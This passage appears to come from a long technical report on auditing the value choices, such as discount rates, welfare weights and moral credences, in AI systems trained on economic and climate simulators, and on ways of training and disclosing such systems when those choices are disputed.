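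No published experiment appears to have trained matched copies of a language model on one simulator with different value settings and then compared them on other tasks. Dubey and colleagues' training results would have been a start, but they are still missing. The experiment would probably take little computing time. Samyani and Jozdien trained for only 100 steps of 512 answers each, and Buchanan and Foster's longer fine-tuning run took about two and a half hours. The copies would need the same starting weights and the same simulated shocks, with several runs per setting to show how much results vary by chance. Another copy, trained on the same prompts with randomly shuffled rewards, would show any change that comes merely from training on economic questions. Without a comparison of this kind on the model in question, an auditor has no good basis for saying whether it has inherited its simulator's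 discount rate.

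## Recovering value choices from a trained system's behaviour

A supplier may let an auditor run a trained system without revealing the reward that trained it. The auditor can still learn about the system's value choices by giving it decisions to make and noting where its answers change. The hard part is ruling out other explanations for the same answers.

### Bracketing a discount rate

Suppose a system does not spend $1 now to avoid $5 of damage in 50 years, but does spend it to avoid $7 of damage. At a constant discount rate r, damage of D dollars in 50 years is worth De^(−50r) today. The first choice means that $5 of damage is worth less than $1 today, so r is above (ln 5)/50, or about 3.2% a year. The second choice means that r is below (ln 7)/50, or about 3.9% a year.

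Asking about $6 would cut this bracket roughly in half. Longer delays also narrow it, because its width is ln(7/5) divided by the number of years. If the answer changed between $5 and $7 at a delay of only 10 years, the bracket would run from 16.1% to 19.5%.

The result is a discount rate on money, so it combines pure time preference (ρ), the wealth effect (ηg) and any discounting the system learned from γ. With 2% growth and no effect from γ, ρ would be between 1.2% and 1.9% if η is 1, and between 0.3% and 1.0% if η is 1.45. Repeating the question in a scenario with no growth removes the wealth effect.

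There is also a trap. A system that doubts the damage will happen makes the same choices as one that discounts it. If the system gives the damage a probability p, the two answers establish only that p·e^(−50r) lies between 1/7 and 1/5, which fits all of these:

| Discount rate | Probability the system gives the damage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% to 20% |
| 2% | 39% to 54% |
| 3% | 64% to 90% |
| 3.5% | 82% to 100% |

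The auditor therefore has to hold the predicted consequences fixed. For a small network, this means testing it in the simulator it was trained on and using that simulator's damage forecasts. For a language model, the auditor can state the damage as certain and ask separately for the model's own forecast.

Testing a second delay can also reveal whether the system doubts that the damage will happen. Suppose it switches at $6 for damage in 50 years. If discounting alone explains this, it should switch at about $2.45 for damage in 25 years. If it discounts at 2% and gives the damage a 45% chance, it should switch at about $3.64. But this test can miss doubt that grows with the delay. A 1% chance each year that something will prevent the damage has the same effect, at every delay, as adding about one percentage point to the discount rate.

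### Finding the weights behind a ranking

Similar reasoning can recover welfare weights from decisions about who gets help. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) develops a method for doing this with government programmes that rank households. A group may rank high because its members gain the most or because the ranking gives their gains extra weight, and these two factors can have opposite effects on the group's rank.

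For example, suppose a programme ranks an indigenous household that would gain 30 units of wellbeing above a non-indigenous one that would gain 20. That order is best if the first household's weight is more than 20/30, or 0.67, of the second's. If the programme also ranks a non-indigenous household that would gain 28 above the indigenous one, the relative weight must be below 28/30, or 0.93. So indigenous households can rank high on average even if the programme gives less weight to each unit they gain.

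The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid cash to poor households. They first estimated how the programme affected consumption, young children's sick days and missed school days for each kind of household, using data from 6,642 households with children of the relevant ages. The programme had started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 villages in 2000, so they could estimate its effect by comparing the two groups. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how the effect varied with household characteristics.

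They then wrote the welfare gain from enrolling household i as

$$\Delta S_i=\mu_i\Big(\Delta v_{i0}+\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,\Delta v_{ij}+C\Big)$$

where μ is the household's welfare weight, Δv₀ is its gain in log consumption, and λ is the value of each other outcome relative to consumption. C is the value of enrolling a household whatever the measured effects. Finally, they searched for the values of μ, λ and C that made the programme's actual ranking most likely, allowing for random errors in the ranking.

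Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than otherwise similar ones. But they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7% lower for them. Given the standard error, that gap is between about 4% and 19%. If everyone had been given equal weight and the values placed on the outcomes had stayed the same, indigenous households' priority would have been 316% higher than that of similar households, instead of 47%.

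The 11.7% comes on top of the curvature already built into log consumption (η = 1), and a different η would change it.

The method was much less successful at recovering the value placed on different outcomes. Taken literally, the ranking implied that preventing a child's sick day was worth minus 8% of a day's consumption, although the margin of error included small positive values. It is harder to separate the values of outcomes that tend to improve together than to recover whose gains count for more when groups gain very different amounts, as they did here.

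This doesn't show that Mexican officials thought indigenous people mattered less. The programme's designers classified households as poor by their income, then approximated that classification using other characteristics. They could have favoured indigenous households for being poor without knowing how much more those households would gain. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that implied preferences can differ from real ones when policymakers have wrong beliefs about a programme's effects, just as doubt about damage can be mistaken for impatience.

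An auditor of a simulator-trained system can simulate each household with and without help, rather than wait for a government to run an experiment. But the auditor still has to decide which outcomes and characteristics go into the formula. The method assumes that omitted outcomes have no value. If the formula omits a characteristic that affected the ranking, such as race, the method may attribute its effect to a related one, such as income.

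### The inverse optimum for taxes

Economists apply a related method, the "inverse optimum", to tax schedules. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2019 version by Nathaniel Hendren, which infers the weight given to different households from the distortions caused by moving money to them.

Suppose taking another $1 from a rich group raises only $0.70 in revenue, because its members earn less when taxes rise. Giving another $1 to a poor group costs $1.10, because its members also work a little less. Each dollar taken from the rich group therefore delivers $0.64 to the poor group. If a planner considers the current tax schedule the best available, the planner must value that $0.64 as much as the $1, and so must value a dollar 1.57 times as much when it goes to the poor group.

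In a tax simulator, the auditor can find the $0.70 and the $1.10 by changing one tax rate slightly, letting the simulated workers adjust, and measuring revenue again. The resulting ratio of 1.57 reflects both the welfare weights and the curvature. If the poor group has a tenth of the rich group's income, the ratio is consistent with equal weights and an η of about 0.2, or with an η of 1 and a weight on the poor group 0.16 times the rich group's.

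The calculation also assumes that the planner found its best tax schedule. If training stopped too early, the method will produce weights that make a mistake look like a deliberate choice. A negative weight, which appears whenever higher taxes on the rich would reduce revenue, is a warning sign of such a mistake. It isn't proof, because the AI Economist's inverse-income score can itself reward making a rich worker poorer.

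### Why one environment isn't enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the whole reward from a system's actions. It is more general than the methods above because it doesn't need to start with a formula for what the reward contains, but without that formula, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. This gives the auditor extra information, because the probability of each action shows how much better it is than the others. Even so, the following reward explains a policy π perfectly for *any* function v that assigns a number to each state:

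$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ measures how random the policy is, and T is the probability of moving to state s′. In a simulator with 400 states, an auditor could freely choose 400 numbers and still explain every action.

For example, suppose a system is trained on a climate simulator with a discount factor of 0.9, and someone changes its reward by adding 10 points in every year that starts with high emissions and subtracting 9 in every year that ends with high emissions. Staying at high emissions forever adds 1 point a year, which is worth 10 points in total after discounting. Cutting emissions immediately adds 10 points once. Every plan from the same starting point gains the same total, so the best policy doesn't change. An auditor who recovered this version of the reward might think the system had been rewarded for keeping emissions high.

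A second discount factor can expose the extra term. With γ at 0.95, the term adds 20 points for staying at high emissions forever but still adds 10 for cutting them immediately. A policy trained on the altered reward would now behave differently from one trained on the original, so an auditor who saw policies trained with both discount factors could tell the two rewards apart. A second environment with different dynamics can also help in this way.

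Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two environments or discount factors differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In a world of 100 squares, two policies were enough, either with two discount factors or with one discount factor and two levels of randomness in the agent's movement.

The theorem requires policies trained for each environment. The auditor can't get this evidence by moving one trained policy into a new simulator, because the policy may keep acting as it did in the old one. The developer would have to train new copies on the same secret reward with a different γ or different dynamics, then give them to the auditor. That would take some computing time, but the developer wouldn't have to disclose the reward.

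Many economic simulators include a variable that nothing else in them affects, such as the weather or a productivity shock. In such a simulator, no number of policies is enough to recover the full reward. One reason is that a reward with 50 extra points in every year of good weather leads to the same decisions as one without them. An auditor may not need the full reward, though. In a model of a firm's investment, policies from two economies with small shocks left the reward undetermined, but they were enough to predict the best policy in an economy with much larger shocks.

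Another solution is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. In the same investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward depended only on sales, remaining capital and new investment, and recovered the exact weights of 1, 1 and −1. An auditor could do the same with a list of outcomes such as output, unemployment and deaths, but omitting an outcome could distort the weights on the others.

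### Putting the choices to a language model

With a language model, an auditor can ask about a trade-off directly. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They varied the larger sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. They found the interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

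They also gave each model two scores that help show whether the rate is meaningful. For the competency score, they told the model which interest rate the user wanted and checked whether it chose accordingly. The reliability score measures how closely the model's ordinary choices fit a single rate.

The implied discount rates of the 16 models, released in 2024 and 2025, ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those rates held for a century, $1 million of damage a century from now would be valued today at about $22,000 at the lowest rate and $11 at the highest. But the longest delay in the test was five years, and the researchers leave open whether the rates carry over to other contexts. A model's choices for a user may also reflect the interest the user could earn in a savings account, which has little to do with how much future people matter.

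The rates barely changed when the researchers gave the user one of 36 different names. That is reassuring, but adding a name is a milder change than the new layout that shifted risk aversion so much in Buchanan and Foster's tests.

Another test measures something closer to a welfare weight. Models assigned tasks to workers and were told to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, but not how to balance the two. Paying everyone equally cost about 30% of the possible revenue. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 and the other 15 models scored below 0.35. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but its runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Its reliability score was 0.65, which gives an auditor reason not to treat that average as a settled preference.

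Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a more general method in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, then fitted a utility to each outcome so that a larger gap made the model more likely to choose the outcome with the higher utility. To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people in different countries and fitted a logarithmic utility curve for each country. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

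Those figures are disturbing, but they don't establish that GPT-4o would allocate medicine this way. The prompt described each option as an observation and asked models which "implied state of the world" they preferred, so a model could consider consequences that the option didn't mention. In a separate test with open-ended questions, even the largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

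Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve rather than a constant discount rate. On this curve, a dollar received after time t is worth 1/(1+kt) now, and the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. If k is 0.1 and t is in years, the average rate is 8.1% over five years but 3.6% over 50. An auditor who measured such a system over five years and assumed a constant rate would badly underestimate the weight it gave to the distant future.

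### When the method changes the answer

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Its 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later are used to estimate the discount rate k, with the delay in days. Four models had a k between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people in earlier research, so by this measure the models discounted the future five to eight times less steeply.

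But the researchers also tested two small Qwen models by changing the later sum until the answer flipped, much as an auditor would when bracketing a discount rate. This gave very different results:

| | k from the questionnaire | Value today of $100 in 30 days | Median k from the search | Value today of $100 in 30 days | Switch points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.013 | $72 | Not tested | – | – |
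| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | 0.018 | $65 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 | 0.057 | $37 | 8 of 27 |

An auditor would judge Qwen3-4B much more patient than people from the questionnaire alone, but less patient than people from the search alone. The search results also varied widely between questions, with k reaching 0.657 for the 4B model. When the researchers asked that model to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that the money would be available immediately. So language models discount less than people on this questionnaire, but may not do so in general.

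Models sometimes appear patient because they have misunderstood the question, and an auditor who doesn't check for this could mistake their confusion for concern about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes added a deadline of one to five years. The ten-year option can't pay out before such a deadline, yet Qwen3-4B chose it about half the time. Only some of the leading commercial models reliably avoided this mistake.

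### What textbook questions miss

Even a consistent answer to a textbook question may not predict what a model does for its users. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested this for attitudes to risk, using 54 models and 547 people. The study kept 29 models that were good enough at economic reasoning and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful.

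The researchers measured risk preferences in three ways. They surveyed each model on how likely it would be to do things such as take a skydiving class. They gave it lottery questions, with a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed payment. They also gave it real dilemmas, many written by study participants, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. They measured how risky each model's advice was and whether it preferred riskier or safer advice from other models.

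The survey answers predicted both the advice that models gave and the advice they preferred, but the lottery answers predicted neither. People's survey answers also predicted which advice they preferred, while their lottery answers didn't. Neither predicted the advice that people wrote for others.

A question about skydiving reveals more about a language model than a question about money, partly because many models treated small lotteries as arithmetic. Offered a 50% chance of $10 or a guaranteed $4, a model can calculate that the gamble pays $5 on average and choose it, regardless of what it would say to someone thinking of leaving a job. On these lotteries, 14 of the 29 models got exactly the score of a system that always maximises the average payout.

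The models' answers differed more clearly when the stakes were $1,000 or more, but they still didn't predict the models' advice. Claude Opus 5, for example, was among the more adventurous models in the survey, yet it chose a guaranteed $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Fish, Sosa and Murthy suggest that its survey score reflects openness to new experiences, while its lottery choices reflect caution about money.

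The surveys have limits too. They explained about 28% of the variation in models' preferred advice, compared with under 2% for people. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey scale was about five percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option, and the 29 models' scores spanned only 1.3 points. The results compare different models, so they don't show that a survey would detect a change in one model after it trained on a simulator. These surveys are also almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model may recognise one and adjust its answers.

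The main lesson for an auditor is that textbook questions can miss a problem or suggest one that doesn't carry over to other decisions. A model might choose between lotteries by expected value and still give reckless pension advice, so a risk-neutral score doesn't show that its advice is sound. Another model might show a strange discount rate when offered $100 now or more later, but never apply that rate to climate policy. The same caution applies to Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions.

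A better test resembles the model's actual work. For a model that will advise a finance ministry, an auditor could write several dozen realistic briefing notes about flood defences, pensions and carbon taxes. Each note would state the costs and consequences as settled facts, and the auditor would change only the size or date of the damage until the model's recommendation flipped. If these recommendations imply a discount rate of about 2% while the model's answer to the "$100 now" question implies 8%, the 2% is the better guide to the advice the ministry will get. If the implied rate varies widely between notes, the model probably doesn't have a single discount rate to recover.

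## Training when the value choices are disputed

Developers can't wait for economists to agree on a discount rate, and an auditor who finds a disputed weight in a reward can't simply tell the developer to use the right one. Developers can train without choosing a single answer in advance. The methods for doing so differ mainly in where the answer is eventually chosen.

### A set of policies instead of one

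If people disagree about how to weigh warming against economic output, the simulator can return the two as separate numbers. The developer then trains many policies, each with a different balance between them, and discards any policy if another does better on one objective and at least as well on the other. The remaining policies form the Pareto set, within which switching policies can improve one objective only by worsening the other.

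The main climate example is JUSTICE, the framework in which Biswas and colleagues trained twelve regional agents to choose yearly emissions cuts and savings rates up to 2300. Its economy and damages come from RICE50+, and its climate comes from FAIR, a fast approximation of much larger climate models. All twelve agents receive the same two rewards, one for temperature and one for world output. The algorithm rescales the rewards, draws 100 pairs of weights, and trains the agents on each weighted sum. Running this with ten random seeds produced a Pareto set of 22 policies.

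They compared three of the 22 with the plan that RICE50+ produces when it maximises a single welfare function:

| Policy | World output | Temperature | Inequality of emissions between regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Highest | Highest | Above the compromise |
| Climate | Lowest at first, later similar to RICE50+ | Lowest | Above the compromise |
| Compromise | Slightly below RICE50+ at first, far above it later | About 3.5°C by 2300 | Lowest on average |
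| RICE50+ | Between the extremes | Well below the compromise in the long run | Rises to about 0.5 by 2100 |

The compromise policy narrowly beats RICE50+ on both objectives, with higher total output and a lower average temperature over the whole period. But RICE50+ was not optimised for those two measures, so a policy trained on them should do better. Oddly, the compromise policy ends up much hotter than RICE50+. Biswas and colleagues attribute this long-run gap to the simpler climate model in RICE50+. If they are right, the compromise policy's small lead may also come from the difference in climate models rather than from better decisions. Running the RICE50+ emissions cuts through FAIR would help settle this.

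The comparison also appears to add up output without discounting, which favours a policy that gives up a little output early for hundreds of trillions of dollars later. A gain of $100 trillion in 2300 is worth about $330 billion in 2015 at a 2% discount rate, and only $360 million at 4.4%.

Fairness wasn't one of the objectives, so the inequality result is a by-product. It uses a Gini index of emissions, which is weak evidence of who is poor or who suffers the damage. The index also counts each region once, whatever its population. If it uses total emissions, Japan and India would have to emit the same amount to get a perfect score, although India has more than ten times as many people. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that designing fair policies would need separate equity objectives, based on outcomes such as regional damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

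### What the two objectives already decide

Biswas and colleagues say they make no policy recommendations and want to show policymakers the trade-offs. Their claim to neutrality is fairly modest, but the two reward formulas still contain several value choices.

The temperature reward is 1 divided by the warming, so it falls less with each additional half-degree. Going from 1.5°C to 2°C lowers it by 0.167, which is 3.5 times the 0.048 drop from 3°C to 3.5°C. Most damage functions instead treat additional warming as more harmful when the planet is already hotter. If damage rises with the square of warming, going from 3°C to 3.5°C adds nearly twice as much damage as going from 1.5°C to 2°C.

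The formula also favours uneven temperatures. Ignoring discounting, a century at 2°C followed by a century at 4°C earns more reward than two centuries at 3°C, which may partly explain why a policy that ends in high temperatures can score well. Biswas and colleagues suggest varying the climate's sensitivity in future training. This reward would then lead agents to choose an even chance of 2°C or 4°C over a certain 3°C. Rawat describes the reward as negative temperature, which would count every half-degree equally, so an auditor should check which version the code uses.

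The output reward is the total-output score described earlier, so a plan that costs Africa $1 trillion and gains the United States $1.1 trillion counts as an improvement. Because all regions share this reward, Africa's agent learns to accept the plan, whereas in RICE-N it would have had an incentive to reject it.

The reward also counts output rather than consumption. Savings rates can go up to 100%, which would leave people nothing to consume, and the reward doesn't penalize this. The paper's main text lists the savings rate as an action, but according to the appendix, savings follow historical data, so this too needs checking in the code.

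Rescaling the rewards makes the weights hard to interpret. A policymaker who is told only that the weights are "50:50" won't know how much lost output is treated as equal to a given rise in temperature. If the algorithm treats a $5 trillion change in output as equal to a change of 0.1 in the temperature reward, equal weights make a year at 2°C instead of 1.5°C as bad as losing $8.3 trillion, and a year at 3.5°C instead of 3°C as bad as losing $2.4 trillion.

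Finally, weighted sums can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two objectives. None dominates another, but with weights that add up to 1, the third policy's weighted sum is always 4, while at least one of the others reaches 5 or more. No pair of weights therefore selects the third. Rawat therefore describes the JUSTICE set as an approximation rather than a list of every efficient policy.

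Attitudes to uncertainty can have a similar effect. Botta, Jansson and Richter (2026), in *Pareto climate economics*, keep the cost of climate action separate from climate damage and never price one in terms of the other. They assume that damage is most uncertain at middling levels of effort, because there are many ways to spend a middling budget. For example:

| Effort | Cost | Best-case damage | Worst-case damage |
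|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, an optimist chooses moderate effort, for a total of 8. A pessimist who looks only at the worst case never chooses it, however damage is weighted against cost. Botta and colleagues conclude that pessimism pushes societies towards either no effort or maximum effort. Their assumption is questionable, because the fat-tailed risks described earlier suggest that doing nothing may be the most uncertain option. But the example shows that keeping the objectives separate still leaves a choice about how to treat risk.

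### One policy with adjustable weights

Training a separate policy for every set of weights soon requires a lot of computation. If the weights vary in steps of 10%, two objectives have 11 possible combinations and five have 1,001. A developer can instead train one policy that takes the weights as input, along with the state of the economy, and vary the weights throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) does this with degrees of belief in different ethical theories, so a designer can change those beliefs later without retraining.

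An auditor can hold the state fixed, change one weight and see where the action changes. Changing the weights also tests the training. If the reward is a weighted sum, raising one objective's weight and lowering the other's should never make the best policy do worse on the first objective. If a higher climate weight produces more warming in the simulator, the network hasn't learned the trade-off properly for those weights.

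A single network that adjusts its policy to different value weights may handle common weights well and unusual ones badly. A minority whose preferred weights were rare in training could then be given a poor policy for its values and conclude that those values are impractical. The developer should therefore train separate policies for a few sets of weights, including extreme ones, and compare their results with those of the adjustable policy.

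### The smallest worst-case regret

The methods described so far require someone to choose the weights. Minimax regret, introduced earlier for cases where the odds are unknown, is a way to choose a plan without weights. The economist Charles Manski has promoted it for climate policy. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) proposed using it when climate models disagree, and they later extended it to disagreement about the discount rate. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) returns to the proposal as a way to stop both sides of the climate debate from arguing as though they were certain.

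Suppose a planner has three options, with these net benefits under a low and a high discount rate:

| Option | Low rate | High rate | Largest regret | Largest regret if the high-rate column is multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong action | 60 | −10 | 15 | 150 |
| Weak action | 20 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| No action | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one under the same discount rate. Strong action is best under the low rate and falls 15 short of weak action under the high rate, so its largest regret is 15. The largest regret is 40 for weak action and 60 for no action, so strong action minimizes the largest regret.

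Multiplying the high-rate column by 10 doesn't change which options supporters of the high rate prefer, or the relative strength of their preferences. But it makes weak action the winning option, as does any multiplier above about 2.7. The method therefore needs a common scale for comparing the two sides' losses, and people who disagree about the discount rate may well disagree about that scale too.

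In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. They worked out the best plan for each of the 42 combinations and added a plan with no emissions cuts. They then calculated every plan's regret in every combination, meaning how much worse it did than the best plan for that combination. Under all nine settings they tried for costs and damages, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, it kept peak warming below 2°C.

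A plan designed for a low rate comes out best largely because the biggest regrets occur when the true rate is 1%. In the central case, a plan designed for 7% then has a regret of up to 13.5, and cutting nothing has a regret of up to 44. If the true rate is 7%, a plan designed for 1% has a regret of at most about 0.4. Part of this difference comes from the unit, because a loss of $1 a year forever is equivalent to losing $100 today at 1% but only $14 at 7%. An equally natural unit is the steady yearly loss that would be just as bad, found by multiplying each regret by the true rate. When the central case is recalculated this way from the published table, the best plan is the one designed for 3% instead of 2%.

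That is a modest shift, and a developer might reasonably conclude that high rates seem a poor choice in either unit. But the range of rates also matters. DeCanio and colleagues went no lower than 1%, partly because their model has no solution at zero. The method doesn't account for how many people hold each view, so adding a single view beyond either end of the range could change the result.

Manski's case for the method is partly political. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), he calls it a reasonable way to handle moral disagreement about the discount rate without assigning probabilities or planning only for the worst case. DeCanio and colleagues add that people with incompatible values may accept a plan that limits how badly any of them does by their own standards. But they concede that if the public is sharply divided, treating policymaking as a political contest may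 be more realistic than assuming a single planner. Manski also acknowledges that their measure of welfare, total world output, ignores who bears the losses.

### Dividing influence among moral views

Another approach gives each moral view a share of the influence. Ecoffet and Lehman start with a credence for each view, which is either the designer's degree of belief in it or the share of people who hold it. The obvious method, adding up the views' rewards weighted by credence, gives a view more influence if its rewards are expressed in larger numbers. Minimax regret has the same problem of scale.

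Their alternatives are meant to give each view influence in proportion to its credence alone. In Nash voting, a separate agent represents each view and casts a fixed budget of votes for or against actions. They tested this on small versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the AI diverts it towards someone else. The agents voted tactically. In a single decision, the agent for the view with the higher credence used all its votes and won, even when far more was at stake for the other view. When a third option would have been a decent compromise, the AI essentially never took it, because it was neither view's favourite.

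Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from each view's own values. The AI chooses the action a with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where C is a view's credence, Q is the total future reward it expects after the action, μ is its average across the available actions, and σ is how widely its values typically vary. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) has a chapter on the method, and Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to decisions made in sequence.

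Variance voting selects weak action from the three climate options when credences are equal, and multiplying the high-rate column by 10 does not change the result. It selects strong action once the credence in the low-rate view exceeds 60%.

The weakness of variance voting is that options that are never chosen can still change the result. Suppose the planner also considers subsidising coal, worth −100 under the low rate and 60 under the high rate. At equal credences, variance voting switches from weak action to strong action, because opposing coal now takes up much of the low-rate view's influence, and supporting it takes up even more of the high-rate view's. Minimax regret switches the other way, from strong to weak. Neither method selects the subsidy. An auditor therefore has to review the full list of allowed actions, including those the trained policy never uses.

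Ecoffet and Lehman found the same flaw, sensitivity to irrelevant options, by adding a "doomsday" button that neither view wanted to press. This flaw is hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule that doesn't use chance must sometimes let irrelevant options affect the result, sometimes override unanimous preferences, or give one voter total control. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) do use chance. They imagine a parliament where each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is thought to be right, and a proposal's probability of winning equals its share of the vote. That gives the majority a reason to bargain, but a government might struggle to defend a climate policy chosen partly by lottery.

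Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that the credence given to a view that judges actions by their consequences should fall when those consequences are hard to predict, and that the reduction can differ between actions. They show that this can lead to choosing an action that every view ranks below another. For example, suppose one view scores two actions 10 and 9, and another scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the first. If the views' credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first action but 0.9 and 0.1 for the second, the weighted totals are 2.8 and 8.2, and the second action is chosen.

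Szabo and Modgil don't think this necessarily counts against changing the credences. In a climate simulator, however, it would let doubts about long-range forecasts reduce the influence of whichever view gives the most weight to the distant future. It seems better to represent that doubt in the forecasts, where evidence can correct it, and use the credences only for moral disagreement.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) judges each plan by how defensible it would look in hindsight, given how things could turn out, rather than by a single combined score. Its test case was whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, a much smaller problem than a national economy.

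### Limits in place of weights

People who can't agree on a weight may still agree on a limit. A developer could train a policy to maximise output while keeping warming below 2°C and every region's income above a minimum. Knoks and Slavkovik write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that most work on aligning AI by reinforcement learning similarly pursues an ordinary goal within ethical constraints. In one of their examples, researchers taught an AI to play Pac-Man well without eating ghosts, although the game rewards eating them. One policy learned to score points, another learned the restriction from demonstrations, and a third component decided which to follow at each moment.

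Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that a single reward number hides the separate reasons for and against an action. Limits keep some of those reasons visible, because a rejected plan can be traced to the limit it broke.

A limit on warming still implies a price per degree. Suppose that holding warming to T degrees costs 5(4 − T)² trillion dollars. A 2°C limit costs $20 trillion, and reducing warming slightly further would cost $20 trillion per degree. A reward that valued each degree at $20 trillion would therefore lead to the same policy. But if emissions cuts turned out to be twice as expensive, that reward would lead to 3°C of warming, while the limit would stay at 2°C and its implied price would double to $40 trillion per degree. A limit therefore makes more sense when there is a real threshold, or when people believe they have a right to be protected whatever the cost, than when someone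 simply chose a round number.

When outcomes are uncertain, developers who set limits still have to make choices about risk. A policy with an even chance of 1°C or 3°C of warming satisfies a 2°C limit on average warming. A limit that allows no chance of exceeding 2°C may be impossible to meet, and one that allows a 10% chance doesn't restrict how severe the warming can be in that 10% of cases. Two limits can also conflict, for example if no available policy meets both the temperature limit and the minimum income. The code then needs a rule for which limit to relax, and developers may not think to write that rule until training fails.

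### Has the value choice only moved?

A sceptic could say that none of these methods removes the disputed value choice. Separate objectives move it into the reward formulas and the later choice from the set, minimax regret moves it into the common scale and the range of views, and voting moves it into the credences and the list of actions. *How to build a campfire* (2026), a paper on energy modelling, makes the related complaint that attempts to build principles of justice into a model don't sufficiently acknowledge uncertainty about values. It adds that inviting stakeholders to take part doesn't automatically produce fairer results, because they bring their own assumptions and interests.

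The sceptic is right that the value choice remains, but it is easier to test when it is explicit. Someone who disagrees with a credence of 60% can change it and see whether the action changes, which is much harder when the same judgement is built into a network trained on one fixed reward. *How to build a campfire* similarly proposes using models to ask what an option's outcomes would imply for a particular question of justice. The next section discusses who should make the final choice from a set of policies.

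How far this reply succeeds depends on the design. Changing the weights in an adjustable policy takes seconds, but replacing JUSTICE's temperature formula means retraining all the policies. Most people who looked at a chart of its 22 policies would not know that they depend on a formula that could be challenged.

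## Disclosing the value choices and letting others challenge them

A finance ministry that buys an AI climate adviser can't object to its discount rate without knowing the rate. Objecting also does little good if nobody has to respond. Governments have dealt with both problems for decades in their rules for assessing their own projects, but AI developers have much less experience with them.

### What a disclosure should contain

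For each value choice, the developer should give the setting, its source, who picked it, which alternatives they tried and which decisions those alternatives changed. They should also list what the score leaves out.

Suppose a ministry asks for a discount rate of 2%, and a developer trains a language model on a climate-economy simulator in which consumption grows by 1.5% a year. The developer checks the reward on two plans. Plan A spends $100,000 on emissions cuts now to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. Plan B costs a rich region $100 and saves $50 for a region with a tenth of its income. With the settings below, plan A lowers the reward and plan B raises it.

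| Value choice | Setting | Source, and who chose it | Alternatives tested | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% a year | UK guidance; ministry economists | 0%, 1.1% | Plan A accepted at 0% (break-even 0.3%) |
| Curvature (η) | 1 | UK guidance; ministry economists | 0.75, 1.25 | Plan A accepted at 0.75 (break-even 0.87) |
| Welfare weights | Equal | Simulator's default; nobody reviewed it | Negishi weights | Plan B rejected |
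| Training discount factor (γ) | 0.995, yearly steps | Training library's default; an engineer kept it | 1 | Plan A accepted |
| End of the run | 150 years, no terminal value | Simulator's default; nobody reviewed it | 300 years | Neither plan |
| Climate sensitivity | Fixed at 3°C | IPCC best estimate; the developer | None | Unknown |
| Left out | Deaths, lost species, harm abroad | No decision recorded | None | Unknown |

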